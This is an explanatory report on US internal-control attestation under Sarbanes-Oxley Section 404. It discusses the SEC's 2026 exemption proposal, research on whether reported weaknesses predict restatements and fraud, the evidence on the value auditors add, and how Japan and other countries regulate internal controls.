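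Georgiev also objects to measuring coverage by market value. An investor who owns shares in one exempt company gains nothing from control audits at Apple or Microsoft. The SEC's percentage is more reassuring to an investor in a fund that tracks the whole market.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group whose members come from finance, business and universities, supports cutting compliance costs and agrees that attestation may cost some smaller companies too much. But it doubts that the SEC can justify a five-year wait for all new companies by pointing to emerging growth companies, since those have revenue below about $1.2 billion. Under the proposal, a new company with a $100 billion float would be exempt, while an established one of the same size would not.

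The committee expects this to matter more as very large AI companies go public. It cites a June 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI had filed for a US share offering after Anthropic. If the SEC adopted the rule unchanged, newly listed AI developers, whatever their size, would not need an outside opinion on their financial controls for at least five years.

The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) also supports simpler categories but calls the five-year exemption poorly tailored and says the others may be too broad. The Center prefers clearer guidance and more risk-based compliance. Its members would lose fees under the proposal, but the research group has no such obvious stake and raises the same objection about large new companies.

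Opponents could also challenge the rule in court if the SEC adopts it. Congress exempted companies that fall outside two categories and left the SEC to define them. Georgiev questions whether that power lets the SEC exempt most public companies by redefining those categories, particularly since US courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic importance.

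The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026.

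## Do reported weaknesses warn of later restatements?

One reason to publish an opinion on controls is to warn investors about errors that nobody has found yet. A company with a material weakness has controls that could let a material misstatement through, so one would expect it to restate its accounts more often than a company without one.

Some researchers start with companies that restated and count how many had reported a weakness beforehand. Others start with companies that reported a weakness and check whether they later restated. Control reports look like poor warnings under the first method and fairly useful ones under the second, and both results can be right.

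### How many restating companies gave a warning?

*Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* (Center for Audit Quality, 2024) examined 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022. Depending on the year, only 8% to 26% of the control reports that preceded a material restatement named any of the accounting issues behind it. In eight of the ten years, 50% to 60% of the reports that followed a restatement disclosed a material weakness. Cunningham (2025) quoted the study's figures to Congress in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*.

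The Center for Audit Quality concluded that managers' disclosures of material weaknesses "are not predictive of restatements". Its members earn fees from control audits, so it had no motive to understate how well the disclosures predict restatements. But it counted a disclosure as a warning only if it mentioned the item later restated. If Calder, the invented tool maker, reported that it had too few qualified accountants and later restated its rebates, the report would count as a miss unless it had mentioned rebates.

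In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied restating companies whose errors they could link to control weaknesses that existed at the time. Only 32.4% of these companies reported any material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. The others told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed.

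In 2015, Rice and Weber published a second study, with Biyu Wu, of 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarizes the study.

| | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a material weakness before restating | 134 | 20% |
| Acknowledged a weakness only when they restated | 314 | 48% |
| Never explicitly acknowledged one | 211 | 32% |

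Some of the 211 may have had sound controls and made a mistake anyway. Excluding them raises the share that gave a warning to 30%, close to the figure in the first study.

These samples cannot include companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and so never had to restate, which is where the warnings did the most good.

### How much does a reported weakness raise the risk?

Mei Feng and Chan Li found in 2010 that companies with a reported material weakness restated at more than twice the rate of other companies. They left out cases where the restatement might have prompted the report, because a restatement is itself evidence of bad controls. In a study by Susan Scholz, 88% of restatements for fraud led to the disclosure of a material weakness.

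*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) reports both results in its review of earlier research, then tests whether weaknesses predict fraud. The study took 14,093 audit opinions on internal controls for fiscal years from late 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse, and checked whether a fraud came to light at the company within three years. It found 127 frauds that led to a settled shareholder lawsuit over the accounts or to action by the SEC or the Justice Department. More than 90% of the cases named the chief executive or chief financial officer.

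They then paired companies that had adverse opinions with similar companies that had none. Fraud later emerged at 2.49% of the first group and 0.92% of the second, a ratio of 2.7. A regression on the whole sample gave a smaller effect. An adverse opinion was associated with an extra 1.24 percentage points of risk, compared with an average risk of 1.6%. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* covers the version of the study published in 2017 and reports that fraud was 80% to 90% more common at companies with a reported weakness than at the average company.

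An adverse opinion might also help people discover fraud, for example by attracting lawyers' attention, even if fraud is no more common at companies that receive one. Donelson and colleagues read the legal complaints for the 36 frauds that followed an adverse opinion. Only three complaints mentioned the weakness, and the result held without those cases. Companies with adverse opinions also had more of the unusual figures that often accompany manipulation, which suggests that fraud really was more common among them.

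Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accountants or unreliable senior managers, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to a single process did not. In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor gave an adverse opinion, but the auditor had reported a weakness in the area of the fraud in only five of them. So a report can be a good reason to distrust a company's accounts even if it doesn't identify which figure is wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's measure counts only reports that identify the right issue, so it would miss most such warnings.

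Other studies examine the quality of earnings, often by looking at accruals. An accrual is an entry for income or expense that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. When Calder records $3.3 million of December rebates that it will pay in February, the entry is an accrual, and it is reliable if Calder then pays about $3.3 million. In 2008, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that companies with weak controls had less reliable accruals, mainly because of honest errors, and that accruals improved after the companies fixed the weaknesses. Jeffrey Doyle and colleagues had also linked weak controls to less reliable accruals in 2007. Company-wide weaknesses again drove the link, and the researchers found no link for weaknesses that companies reported under Section 404.

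Investors may demand a higher return for the extra risk. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025) cites a 2009 study by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, which found that the return shareholders demanded changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after auditors confirmed that a company's controls had improved or worsened. Cunningham, however, sees little evidence in the literature that adverse reports in general lower share prices or raise the cost of capital.

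### How a useful warning can miss most restatements

Suppose 40 of 1,000 companies will restate their accounts next year. Eight of those 40 have reported a material weakness, and so have 48 of the other 960.

| | Will restate | Will not restate | Total | Risk of restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported a weakness** | 8 | 48 | 56 | 14% |
| **Reported none** | 32 | 912 | 944 | 3.4% |
| **All companies** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

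These figures are invented, but the overall risk is realistic. According to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), about 3% of companies a year made a material restatement from 2005 to 2024.

In the example, a company that reports a weakness is about four times as likely to restate as one that does not, which is useful for an investor to know. But 32 of the 40 restatements, or 80%, are by companies that reported no weakness, because that group is much larger. Of the 56 companies that reported a weakness, 48 do not restate. Their reports were not necessarily wrong, since a weakness need not lead to an error.

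A report that a company has no material weakness is much less informative than a report that it has one. It lowers the risk of a later restatement from 4% to 3.4%, which would hardly change anyone's decision to buy the shares.

Whether the warnings are useful therefore depends on how the share of restatements that come with a warning compares with the share of all companies that report weaknesses. If 200 of the 1,000 companies had reported one, including the same eight, the risk among them would be 4%, and investors would learn nothing from the reports. Coates told Congress that 10% to 20% of public companies report material weaknesses, according to the House Financial Services Committee's hearing transcript, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025).

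By this test, Rice and Weber's 32.4% looks better than it did at first. Auditors found material weaknesses in 10.6% of the opinions that Donelson and colleagues collected, so reported weaknesses were about three times as common among Rice and Weber's restating companies. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ and a company whose accounts were wrong for several years had several chances to report a weakness.

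### Why do so many restatements come without warning?

Some restatements have little to do with the company's own controls. In 2021, more than 1,000 restatements came from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money to buy another business. These restatements followed an SEC staff statement on how to account for SPAC warrants, which give investors a right to buy shares later. An auditor testing approvals and reconciliations a year earlier could hardly have predicted them.

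Timing explains some of the others, because a year-end opinion can't cover a weakness that arises the following April. The Center for Audit Quality's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) reports that 46% of restatements in 2022 affected only unaudited quarterly accounts. If a company corrects its spring figures in the autumn, it may not yet have published any control report for that year.

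In other cases, neither the company nor its auditor reported a weakness that existed. Calvin (2017) examined whether auditors find and disclose all existing material weaknesses, a question that Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, had put to academics two years earlier.

Rice and Weber's results suggest that incentives affect whether companies report the weaknesses they have. Companies were less likely to report them if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Companies with a new auditor or new managers were more likely to report them, perhaps because newcomers had less reason to defend the old controls.

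Clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to report existing weaknesses. Rice and Weber warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because auditors also affect which companies restate. If the largest firms catch the obvious errors before publication, the remaining restatements may come from weaknesses that are harder to spot.

Honest reporting can also have bad consequences. Rice, Weber and Wu compared the 134 companies that had reported a weakness before restating with the 525 that restated without having reported one. They adjusted for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted.

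| After the restatement | Increase in likelihood for companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15–26% |
| New auditor | 6–9% |

The researchers found no sign that companies were penalized for failing to report a weakness, even when they looked only at cases with evidence of deliberate misstatement. Their explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. Weber told the American Accounting Association that the researchers were only mildly surprised by the lack of penalties for not reporting weaknesses, but much more surprised that companies were penalized for reporting them.

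The study includes only companies that restated, so it does not prove that a manager who finds a weakness should keep quiet. A company that reports a weakness and repairs it may avoid both the restatement and the lawsuit. The companies that gave a warning may also have had worse problems than the adjustments captured, so some of the dismissals may have been deserved. But a manager who doubts that the repair will work in time, or who is responsible for the misstatement, has a reason to hide the weakness, and these are the companies investors most need to be warned about.

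### Are controls built to satisfy the auditor?

Cunningham blames the control audit. In his view, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the audit of controls on the same level as the audit of the accounts, although good controls are only a means to accurate accounts. Companies then learned to design controls that an auditor can easily test, which are not always the ones that catch the most errors.

At Calder, for example, the controller's review of the year-end rebate estimate depends on how well she questions the sales figures. An auditor can't see that directly, so Calder might add a ten-line checklist for her to sign. The checklist makes the review much easier to audit, but it doesn't improve her questions, and filling it in takes time she could have spent on the estimate.

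Cunningham also argues that control audits distract auditors from difficult accounting judgments, which often cause restatements. He cites practitioners who say that audit teams spend less time on these judgments because they must document controls so thoroughly, and that partners have to answer inspectors' questions about last year's controls while trying to finish this year's audit. He concludes that control reports have become "postmortems, not early warnings", and wants regulators to put the accuracy of the accounts first.

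He offers no measurements of how auditors divide their time, and the Center for Audit Quality's figures do not show why the warnings were missing. But a finding by Donelson and colleagues fits his argument. They traced 35 of the adverse opinions that preceded a fraud, and in 18 cases the auditor later gave the company a clean control opinion before the fraud came to light. They suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the weakness. They also caution that the result is hard to interpret, because a company could repair its controls properly while an old fraud remained hidden in its accounts.

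Cunningham also cites a study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Only 59% fixed them within a year, and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. Disclosing a weakness therefore does not always lead a company to fix it promptly. The reports may still have worked as warnings, because investors in those companies kept hearing about the problem.

### What do restatement counts show?

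Cunningham's other main evidence is that restatements "remain common" more than twenty years after the Act. He noted that they rose 10% in 2024 and that Macy's, Archer Daniels Midland and the railroad CSX were among the companies that restated. Zank (2024) reported that 140 companies had to reissue their accounts in the first ten months of 2024, up from 122 in the same months of 2023.

According to Ideagen's later *Financial restatements report*, however, the number of restatements fell 18% in 2025, to the second-lowest level in 20 years.

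| Year | Restatements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,788 | Cunningham |
| 2013 | 858 | Center for Audit Quality |
| 2022 | 402 | Center for Audit Quality |
| 2024 | 477 | Ideagen |
| 2025 | 391 | Ideagen |

The long-term fall in restatements is too large to come from differences in counting, though the sources may not count the same way and the Center for Audit Quality treats the SPAC restatements of 2021 separately. The drop in the number of public companies explains some of the fall, as Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements* notes, but only some. By Cunningham's own figures, the number of public companies has fallen by about two-fifths since the Act, while restatements fell by 78% from 2006 to 2025.

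Defenders of the Act credit it for the fall in restatements. Coates, a Harvard law professor and former general counsel of the SEC, argues that restatements rose at first because better audits uncovered more errors, then fell because companies improved their controls. He accepts that companies still make mistakes, but told the House subcommittee that fraudulent misstatements have not returned to anything near their pre-Act level. The Center for Audit Quality found fraud in 3% of all restatements from 2013 to 2022, and in 7% of the material ones.

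Schiffrin (2025), in *The Cost of Noncompliance with Financial Regulation*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Better Markets, complains that when laws against corporate crime succeed, people start calling for their revision. When a control stops an error, the company has nothing to restate, so restatement figures omit the errors that controls prevent. The complaint is a fair answer to anyone who judges control audits only by the errors that got through.

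But the same reasoning makes it hard to show that the audits work. If a rise in restatements means better detection and a fall means better prevention, either trend supports the law. The fall in restatements also coincided with stricter rules on auditors' independence, as Abigail Allen, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, reminded the subcommittee. Accounting standards became simpler in some areas, and companies may have become more willing to call their errors immaterial.

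A comparison between companies is more informative than a national total. In *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors*, Allen (2025) reports that financial reporting improved at mature companies after control audits began. She and her coauthors found no such improvement, in either restatements or accruals, at young companies that were not yet profitable and still spending heavily on growth. If she is right, neither Cunningham's view nor Coates's holds for every kind of company.

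The missing warnings have also led people to recommend opposite remedies. Cunningham wants auditors to concentrate less on controls and more on the accounts. Rice, Weber and Wu want the SEC to enforce Section 404 strictly, so that hiding a weakness becomes riskier than reporting it. Rice and Weber found that companies were more likely to report their existing weaknesses when their auditors put in more effort, which favors the second remedy. This suggests that extra audit work doesn't mostly produce paperwork, although effort on an audit as a whole is not the same as effort on its control tests.

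## What does an outside auditor add to management's own assessment?

A company that needs attestation publishes two conclusions about its internal controls each year, one from management and one from its auditor. The two almost never differ. SEC staff searched a commercial database of company filings and found only two disagreements.

Matching verdicts don't necessarily mean that the auditor adds nothing, because managers and auditors talk before either side publishes. Suppose the managers of Calder, the fictional tool maker, plan to call their controls effective, but the auditor then finds a material weakness. The managers will almost certainly change their report, because the auditor would otherwise have to point out the omission. Readers then see two matching verdicts and can't tell who found the weakness.

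### Why exempt companies are a poor comparison

The obvious alternative is to compare companies that need attestation with companies that only assess themselves. The SEC sorts companies into three tiers, mainly by public float, and its staff calculated the following averages:

| | Top tier | Middle tier | Exempt tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies that need attestation** | All | Most (632 of 757 in 2024) | None |
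| **Managers reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024** | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| **Of those reporting ineffective controls in 2024, share that had done so four years running** | 11% | 30% | 69% |
| **Restated the year's accounts for a material error, 2021–2023** | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The last row excludes emerging growth companies from the middle and exempt tiers. The rate for these companies averaged 14.7%, but the wave of SPAC restatements inflated that average. The rate for 2023 was 7.9%.

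Exempt companies are smaller and often younger, and would probably have worse controls whoever examined them, so the second row doesn't prove that auditors make companies fix their controls or that self-assessing managers are frank. In 2021, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, 71.5% of adverse assessments by managers cited a lack of trained accounting staff, compared with 48.7% of those by auditors. A company that can't afford another accountant may report the same weakness year after year.

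Exempt companies report ineffective controls 2.7 times as often as those in the middle tier, yet restate their financial statements only slightly more often. The SEC notes that many exempt companies have little or no revenue, and therefore less to get wrong. More of their errors may also go undetected, since a company restates only after someone has found a mistake.

GAO's sample of 100 restatements has similar problems. Overall, 93 companies cited ineffective controls in some form, while 73% of the exempt companies and 59% of the others cited both ineffective controls and a material weakness. In groups this small, a gap between 73% and 59% would appear by chance about one time in seven even if there were no real difference. And because every company in the sample had restated, the sample shows only what companies wrote about their controls once they knew their accounts were wrong, not whether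 attestation prevents restatements.

Researchers have tried to do better by examining auditors' files, following companies whose obligations changed, and comparing companies just above and just below a threshold.

### Who finds the flaws?

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) got data from several audit firms on control audits in 2004 and 2005, at companies with revenue of up to $1 billion. The data recorded who had found each deficiency and how management and the auditor had each graded it, which the published reports don't show.

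Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls* reports that auditors had found 72% of the deficiencies that companies had not yet repaired. When managers did find a flaw, they tended to rate it as less severe than the auditor did, and auditors frequently overruled them. Many companies with clean control opinions also had numerous lesser flaws, which investors never heard about.

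The accounting professor Joseph Carcello told Congress that this was the most compelling evidence for attestation. Carcello (2012) noted in *Statement of Joseph V. Carcello* that many of the flaws found by auditors' tests of controls were in the control environment, which is often weak at companies that commit fraud, or in controls over revenue, the account that fraudsters most often misstate. An auditor who checked only the accounts would have skipped many of those tests.

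The three-quarters figure probably understates what managers can do. It leaves out any flaw managers found and fixed before the auditor arrived, and it comes from the first two years of the requirement, when many companies were still learning how to assess themselves. Managers who know an auditor is coming may also leave some of the searching to the auditor. Bedard and Graham suggest the opposite, that knowing the auditor would test the same controls should have made managers try harder. Both effects seem plausible, and the files can't show how hard managers would have looked without an audit.

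The finding on severity grades is more robust because it concerns flaws that managers had already found. Managers have an obvious reason to understate how serious a flaw is, and here outside auditors corrected them. SEC (2019) gives the same two purposes for attestation, which may reveal a serious flaw that managers missed or one that they found but did not properly characterize.

An adverse opinion from the auditor can also force changes. Carcello cites work by Chan Li, Lili Sun and Michael Ettredge (2010), who found that companies with adverse opinions were more likely to lose their chief financial officer. These companies also tended to hire a better-qualified replacement, and controls were then more likely to improve.

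### Do companies admit weaknesses without an auditor?

Small companies provided a natural experiment. Those above the $75 million threshold began self-assessment and auditor attestation together in 2004, while those below it began self-assessment alone at the end of 2007.

Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, compared small companies undergoing their first control audits with companies that were exempt from those audits but whose managers had begun reporting on controls. The share of companies disclosing material weaknesses rose substantially in the first group and by a similar amount in the second. Audit fees more than doubled in the first group in 2004 and stayed high, while exempt companies' fees grew by about 10% a year. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that a manager's report plus an ordinary financial statement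 audit might give small companies most of the disclosure at a lower cost.

This seems to contradict Bedard and Graham because the two studies counted different things. Bedard and Graham counted deficiencies of every severity, while Kinney and Shepardson counted only published material weaknesses. Exempt companies also have an ordinary audit, which can turn up serious flaws, so their managers never assess the controls entirely alone.

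Self-assessment may have improved the accounts as well. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) studied companies with market values below $150 million. After exempt companies began assessing themselves, their risk of a material misstatement fell more than it did at slightly larger companies that already had control audits. This is good evidence for self-assessment but weaker evidence against attestation, because the companies with control audits had started three years earlier and may already have made the easy improvements.

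A similar rise in disclosure doesn't show that exempt companies disclose everything, either. If they have more weaknesses to begin with, they should report more. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated how much exempt companies left out and what it cost, for the years 2007 to 2014:

| Effect of the exemption | Estimate |
|---|---|
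| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower future earnings at companies that did not report or fix their weaknesses | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because investors did not know of the weaknesses | $935 million |

On these figures, the exemption cost more than it saved, but the three amounts can't simply be added up. The $935 million is mostly a transfer between investors, because people who sold while the share price was too high gained what the buyers lost. This is unfair to the buyers, but it doesn't make investors as a group $935 million poorer.

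To cover its own fees, attestation would have had to prevent a little over half of the $719 million in lost earnings, and more once staff time and consultants are included. That may be optimistic, since many companies take years to fix a weakness even after they report it. Poorly run companies also tend to have both bad controls and low earnings, and an auditor can't fix poor management. The calculation itself relies on an estimate of how many weaknesses went undisclosed, because nobody can observe them directly.

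The weaknesses that exempt companies do report seem informative. GAO cites Binod Guragai and Paul Hutchinson (2019), who found that reported weaknesses were associated with restatements at both exempt and non-exempt companies.

### Are the accounts more reliable?

An auditor may find many flaws without improving the published accounts. Jenny McCallen and three colleagues tested this for companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, and described the results in a CLS Blue Sky Blog article.

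Their method relies on the $75 million threshold, but some companies below it had attestation and some above it did not. One reason is that a company that already had control audits kept needing them until its float fell below $50 million, a limit that the SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) raised to $60 million. The researchers allowed for this with a "fuzzy" version of the threshold comparison. Suppose that 90% of companies just above the line have attestation and 30% of those just below it do, and that the restatement rate is 4.4% above and 5.0% below. Crossing the line changes attestation status for only 60% of companies, so dividing the 0.6-point gap in restatement rates by 0.6 gives the estimated effect of attestation, a reduction of one percentage point.

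McCallen and her colleagues found no such benefit. Companies with attestation did not have fewer restatements or more reliable accruals. They were slightly less likely to report control deficiencies, which the researchers took as a sign that these companies had put more effort into their controls. The deficiencies that exempt companies reported on their own predicted restatements just as well.

In *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits: Are Two Audits Better than One?* (2019), Lori Bhaskar, Joseph Schroeder and Marcy Shepardson compared small companies whose auditors gave opinions on both internal controls and the accounts with small companies whose auditors gave an opinion only on the accounts. They found that financial reporting was worse at the companies with both opinions. If the control audits caused this, the result supports Cunningham's argument that they distract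 auditors from difficult accounting judgments. However, companies with control audits may be more complicated than others of similar size, or may discover more of their own past errors.

The 2020 exemption of low-revenue companies from auditor attestation provided another test. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) compared companies below the new $100 million revenue limit with companies just above it, before and after the change. If attestation had been improving the first group's accounts, their quality should have fallen relative to the second group's. The study found no evidence of this in material weaknesses, misstatements or accruals.

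But these companies had all had control audits until recently, and controls that an auditor has just tested probably won't fail within a year or two. The SEC expects any effects of its new proposal to be gradual for the same reason. Companies with little revenue also have simpler accounts than most. SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee, who dissented from the 2020 exemption, thought the SEC's analysis needed more scrutiny. In her *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements*, she pointed to a chart that seemed to show share prices rising when low-revenue companies disclosed ineffective controls. The public had no chance to comment on the chart before the SEC voted.

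All of these studies are also limited by how rare material restatements are. If losing attestation raised a company's yearly risk of a material restatement from 5% to 6%, researchers would need, by a standard calculation, about 8,000 yearly observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The whole middle tier had 757 companies in 2024. A study that finds "no evidence" of harm can probably rule out a doubling of the risk, but not an increase of a fifth.

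Fairly good evidence shows that auditors of small companies find control flaws that managers miss and raise severity ratings that managers set too low, but there is no comparable evidence that this makes the annual accounts more reliable. One possible explanation is that better controls mostly help in areas these studies barely measure, such as the unaudited quarterly reports.

### Why do so few companies volunteer?

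Few exempt companies choose attestation. The share never rose above about 7% from 2005 to 2011, and it was below 6% in 2024. McCallen and colleagues found that companies exempted in 2020 rarely kept attestation, although they had already paid the start-up costs.

Investors may not have given companies much reason to get a voluntary attestation. Until the SEC added a check box to the cover page in 2020, readers had to look through the annual report to learn whether it contained an attestation. GAO asked three credit rating agencies about voluntary attestations. Representatives of two said an attestation would raise their confidence in a company's reporting, and the third said it might not affect the rating.

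Some managers also have personal reasons to decline an outside audit. The SEC observes that ineffective controls are associated with more insider trading and fraud, so the managers with the most to lose from an audit are also the least likely to request one. Even honest managers might hesitate, because lawsuits can follow a reported weakness.

Some executives value the audit. In a survey of 14 biotech executives by Lewis and White, respondents thought attestation improved their controls and the reliability of their accounts. They saw smaller benefits for detecting fraud and raising capital. Respondents to a larger survey of corporate insiders in 2008 and 2009, cited by the SEC, judged that the benefits of attestation outweighed its costs, especially as they gained experience with it. But fewer people answered that question than the others, and those who liked the audits may have been more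 willing to reply.

### What about larger companies?

Most of this research covers companies with floats around $75 million or revenue around $100 million, because the thresholds were set at those levels. The SEC's 2026 proposal would exempt companies with floats of up to $2 billion. Some evidence about larger companies comes from acquisitions.

When a company buys another business, it may leave the new business out of its control audit for the first year. If Calder bought a maker of drill bits in October, its auditor could give a clean opinion that did not cover that business. A study reported by CFO examined 1,803 acquisitions by 925 companies over nine years. All the buyers needed attestation and used a Big Four auditor, and each business they bought was big enough to have needed attestation on its own.

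Companies that left the new business out were more likely to misstate their accounts in the following year, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2019). Their share prices also reacted worse to the news, particularly after AS 5 made control audits cheaper and an omission harder to justify. Some of these companies probably chose to leave the business out because its controls were poor, which would explain the misstatements without showing that an audit would have prevented them. The share prices at least suggest that investors in larger companies notice when the auditor's opinion doesn't cover the whole company.

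The SEC argues that the companies it wants to exempt need auditors' attestation less than today's exempt companies do, because they are more established and more analysts and institutional investors watch them. It also concedes that their controls may be good partly because auditors have been testing them. If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers will be able to follow the 964 top-tier companies that lose the requirement, but it may take a long time to learn whether the auditors' testing made a difference. At the top tier's present rate, about 15 of those companies would restate for a material error each year, so even an increase of a third would add only about five.

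## How do other countries check internal controls?

Most large economies hold someone at a listed company responsible for its internal controls, but they differ on whether an outside auditor must test that person's claims. Auditors in Japan, South Korea, China and India report on controls every year. Executives in Canada and boards in the United Kingdom vouch for the controls, but neither country requires an auditor to test them. The European Union asks companies only to describe their controls.

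The entries for Japan, South Korea, China and Canada draw on *事務局参考資料（国内外の内部統制報告制度）* (2022), a comparison by Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) of the rules in force in October 2022.

| | Legal basis | Start | Companies covered | Criteria | Controls covered | Auditor's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Financial Instruments and Exchange Act | Fiscal years from April 2008 | Listed | National standards adapted from COSO | Financial reporting | Audits management's report |
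| **South Korea** | Act on External Audit of Stock Companies | 2006 | Listed, in stages by size | National framework based on COSO | Financial reporting | Review, raised to an audit by a 2018 amendment |
| **China** | Basic Standard for Enterprise Internal Control | January 2011 | Listed, in stages | The Basic Standard | All controls for the company, financial reporting for the auditor | Audits the controls |
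| **India** | Companies Act 2013 | Fiscal years from April 2015 | Most companies, except smaller private ones | Usually guidance from the auditors' institute | Financial statements for the auditor, more for boards of listed companies | Gives an opinion on the controls |
| **Canada** | National Instrument 52-109 | December 2008 | Listed, with lighter duties for small "venture" companies | A recognized framework, usually COSO | Financial reporting | None |
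| **United Kingdom** | Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | Fiscal years from January 2026 | Two categories of listed company | None prescribed | All material controls | Reads the board's declaration |
| **European Union** | Accounting Directive | 2008 | Listed on regulated markets | None prescribed | Financial reporting | Checks the description against the accounts |

### Japan audits the report, not the controls

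Japan passed its internal control law in June 2006, after its own accounting scandals. It used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the COSO framework as models, according to the FSA's *事務局資料（内部統制報告制度について）* (2022), a briefing for the Business Accounting Council, which writes the Japanese standards. A cabinet order (English version from Japanese Law Translation) makes the council's standards the accepted criteria for both management's assessment and the audit. The standards follow COSO fairly closely but treat a company's response to information technology as a separate element of control.

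The main difference from US practice is that Japanese auditors give an opinion on management's report about the controls, not on the controls themselves. AS 2 had required both opinions, but the United States has kept only the one on the controls themselves. The FSA argues that Japan's approach keeps managers responsible for the controls and lets one auditor handle both audits efficiently.

If Calder, the invented tool maker, were listed in Tokyo and its managers reported the missed rebate checks as a serious weakness, the auditor would give a clean opinion because the managers' report would be correct. If the managers had left rebates out of their assessment, the auditor could not assess them in the managers' place and would consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer.

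Much depends on what managers decide to assess. They assess company-wide controls almost everywhere, but may leave out small subsidiaries that fall outside the first 95% of sales. For individual processes, they select locations from the largest down until they have covered about two-thirds of sales. At those locations they assess the processes behind sales, receivables and stock, then add any others that seem important. Managers and auditors can easily agree on this method, but it may leave a small foreign subsidiary unexamined for years.

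Japan has relaxed the rules twice. In 2011 it let companies rotate some of their tests between years, and it renamed the material weakness a "deficiency that must be disclosed", because the old Japanese term seemed to suggest that the company itself was defective. Since a 2014 amendment, newly listed companies have been able to skip the audit of their control report for three years, unless they have capital of at least ¥10 billion or liabilities of at least ¥100 billion. The five-year exemption the SEC proposed in 2026 has no such size limit.

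### Most Japanese weaknesses come out late

The FSA counted how many companies reported ineffective controls in their original reports, and how many first reported effective controls and later changed the answer:

| Fiscal year | Control reports | Ineffective in the original report | Changed to ineffective by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,670 | 56 | 33 |
| 2011 | 3,589 | 17 | 69 |
| 2014 | 3,583 | 24 | 85 |
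| 2017 | 3,695 | 27 | 74 |
| 2021 | 3,850 | 41 | 5 |

For fiscal 2010 through 2017, companies reported ineffective controls on time in 201 cases and only in a later correction in 592. Investors therefore learned of about three-quarters of the known cases after the company had told them its controls were effective. The 2021 figures look better mainly because there had been little time to discover problems.

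One discovery can lead a company to correct several reports. Sankyo Frontier, a Japanese company, investigated improper accounting at some of its sales offices and announced in *調査委員会の調査報告書受領に関するお知らせ* (2022) that it would correct five years of control reports on a single day. It did not correct its past annual reports because the effect on profit was immaterial. Corrections therefore outnumber the companies that reported weaknesses late.

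### What does a low rate mean?

In fiscal 2021, 1.1% of Japanese companies originally reported ineffective controls, compared with a recent average of 5.2% in the top tier of US companies. The Japanese figure is lower even though it includes many small companies, which usually have worse controls.

A low rate is good news only if the checks would have found the weaknesses that exist. Consider two imaginary countries with 1,000 companies each, where a fifth of the missed weaknesses eventually come to light through an error or a scandal:

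| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a material weakness | 20 | 100 |
| Share that the checks find | 50% | 10% |
| **Reported on time** | **10** | **10** |
| Missed | 10 | 90 |
| Come to light later | 2 | 18 |

Both countries report a rate of 1%, but their later corrections distinguish them. Japan, with 24 timely reports and 85 corrections for fiscal 2014, looks much more like Country B. If all 109 companies had a serious weakness at the time, the original reports disclosed at most 22% of the weaknesses, and less if others remain unreported.

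Hindsight may exaggerate the problem. A company that has just uncovered a fraud is under pressure to say that its controls were bad, even if someone got around controls that normally worked. A direct opinion from the auditor might not fix the problem. American auditors give one, and most of the restating companies that Rice and Weber studied still gave no warning of weak controls.

The causes that Japanese companies gave also suggest weaknesses that any auditor would find hard to test. In reports filed between July 2021 and June 2022, the most common cause was a poor attitude to compliance (19 cases), followed by weak monitoring and senior executives having too much power (15 each). At one company, the former chief had pushed staff to book sales early, or invent them, to meet excessive targets. A shortage of trained accountants, the cause American managers cite most often, is easier to see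 and to admit.

### The 2023 revision

The FSA asked the large audit firms about recent corrections and learned that 20–30% involved a weakness outside the area management had chosen to assess. It partly blamed companies that treated the two-thirds figure as a target and stopped there. It also objected that the corrected reports explained too little. One company replaced "effective" with "not effective" after a problem at its Chinese subsidiary, without saying why it had never assessed that subsidiary's sales process.

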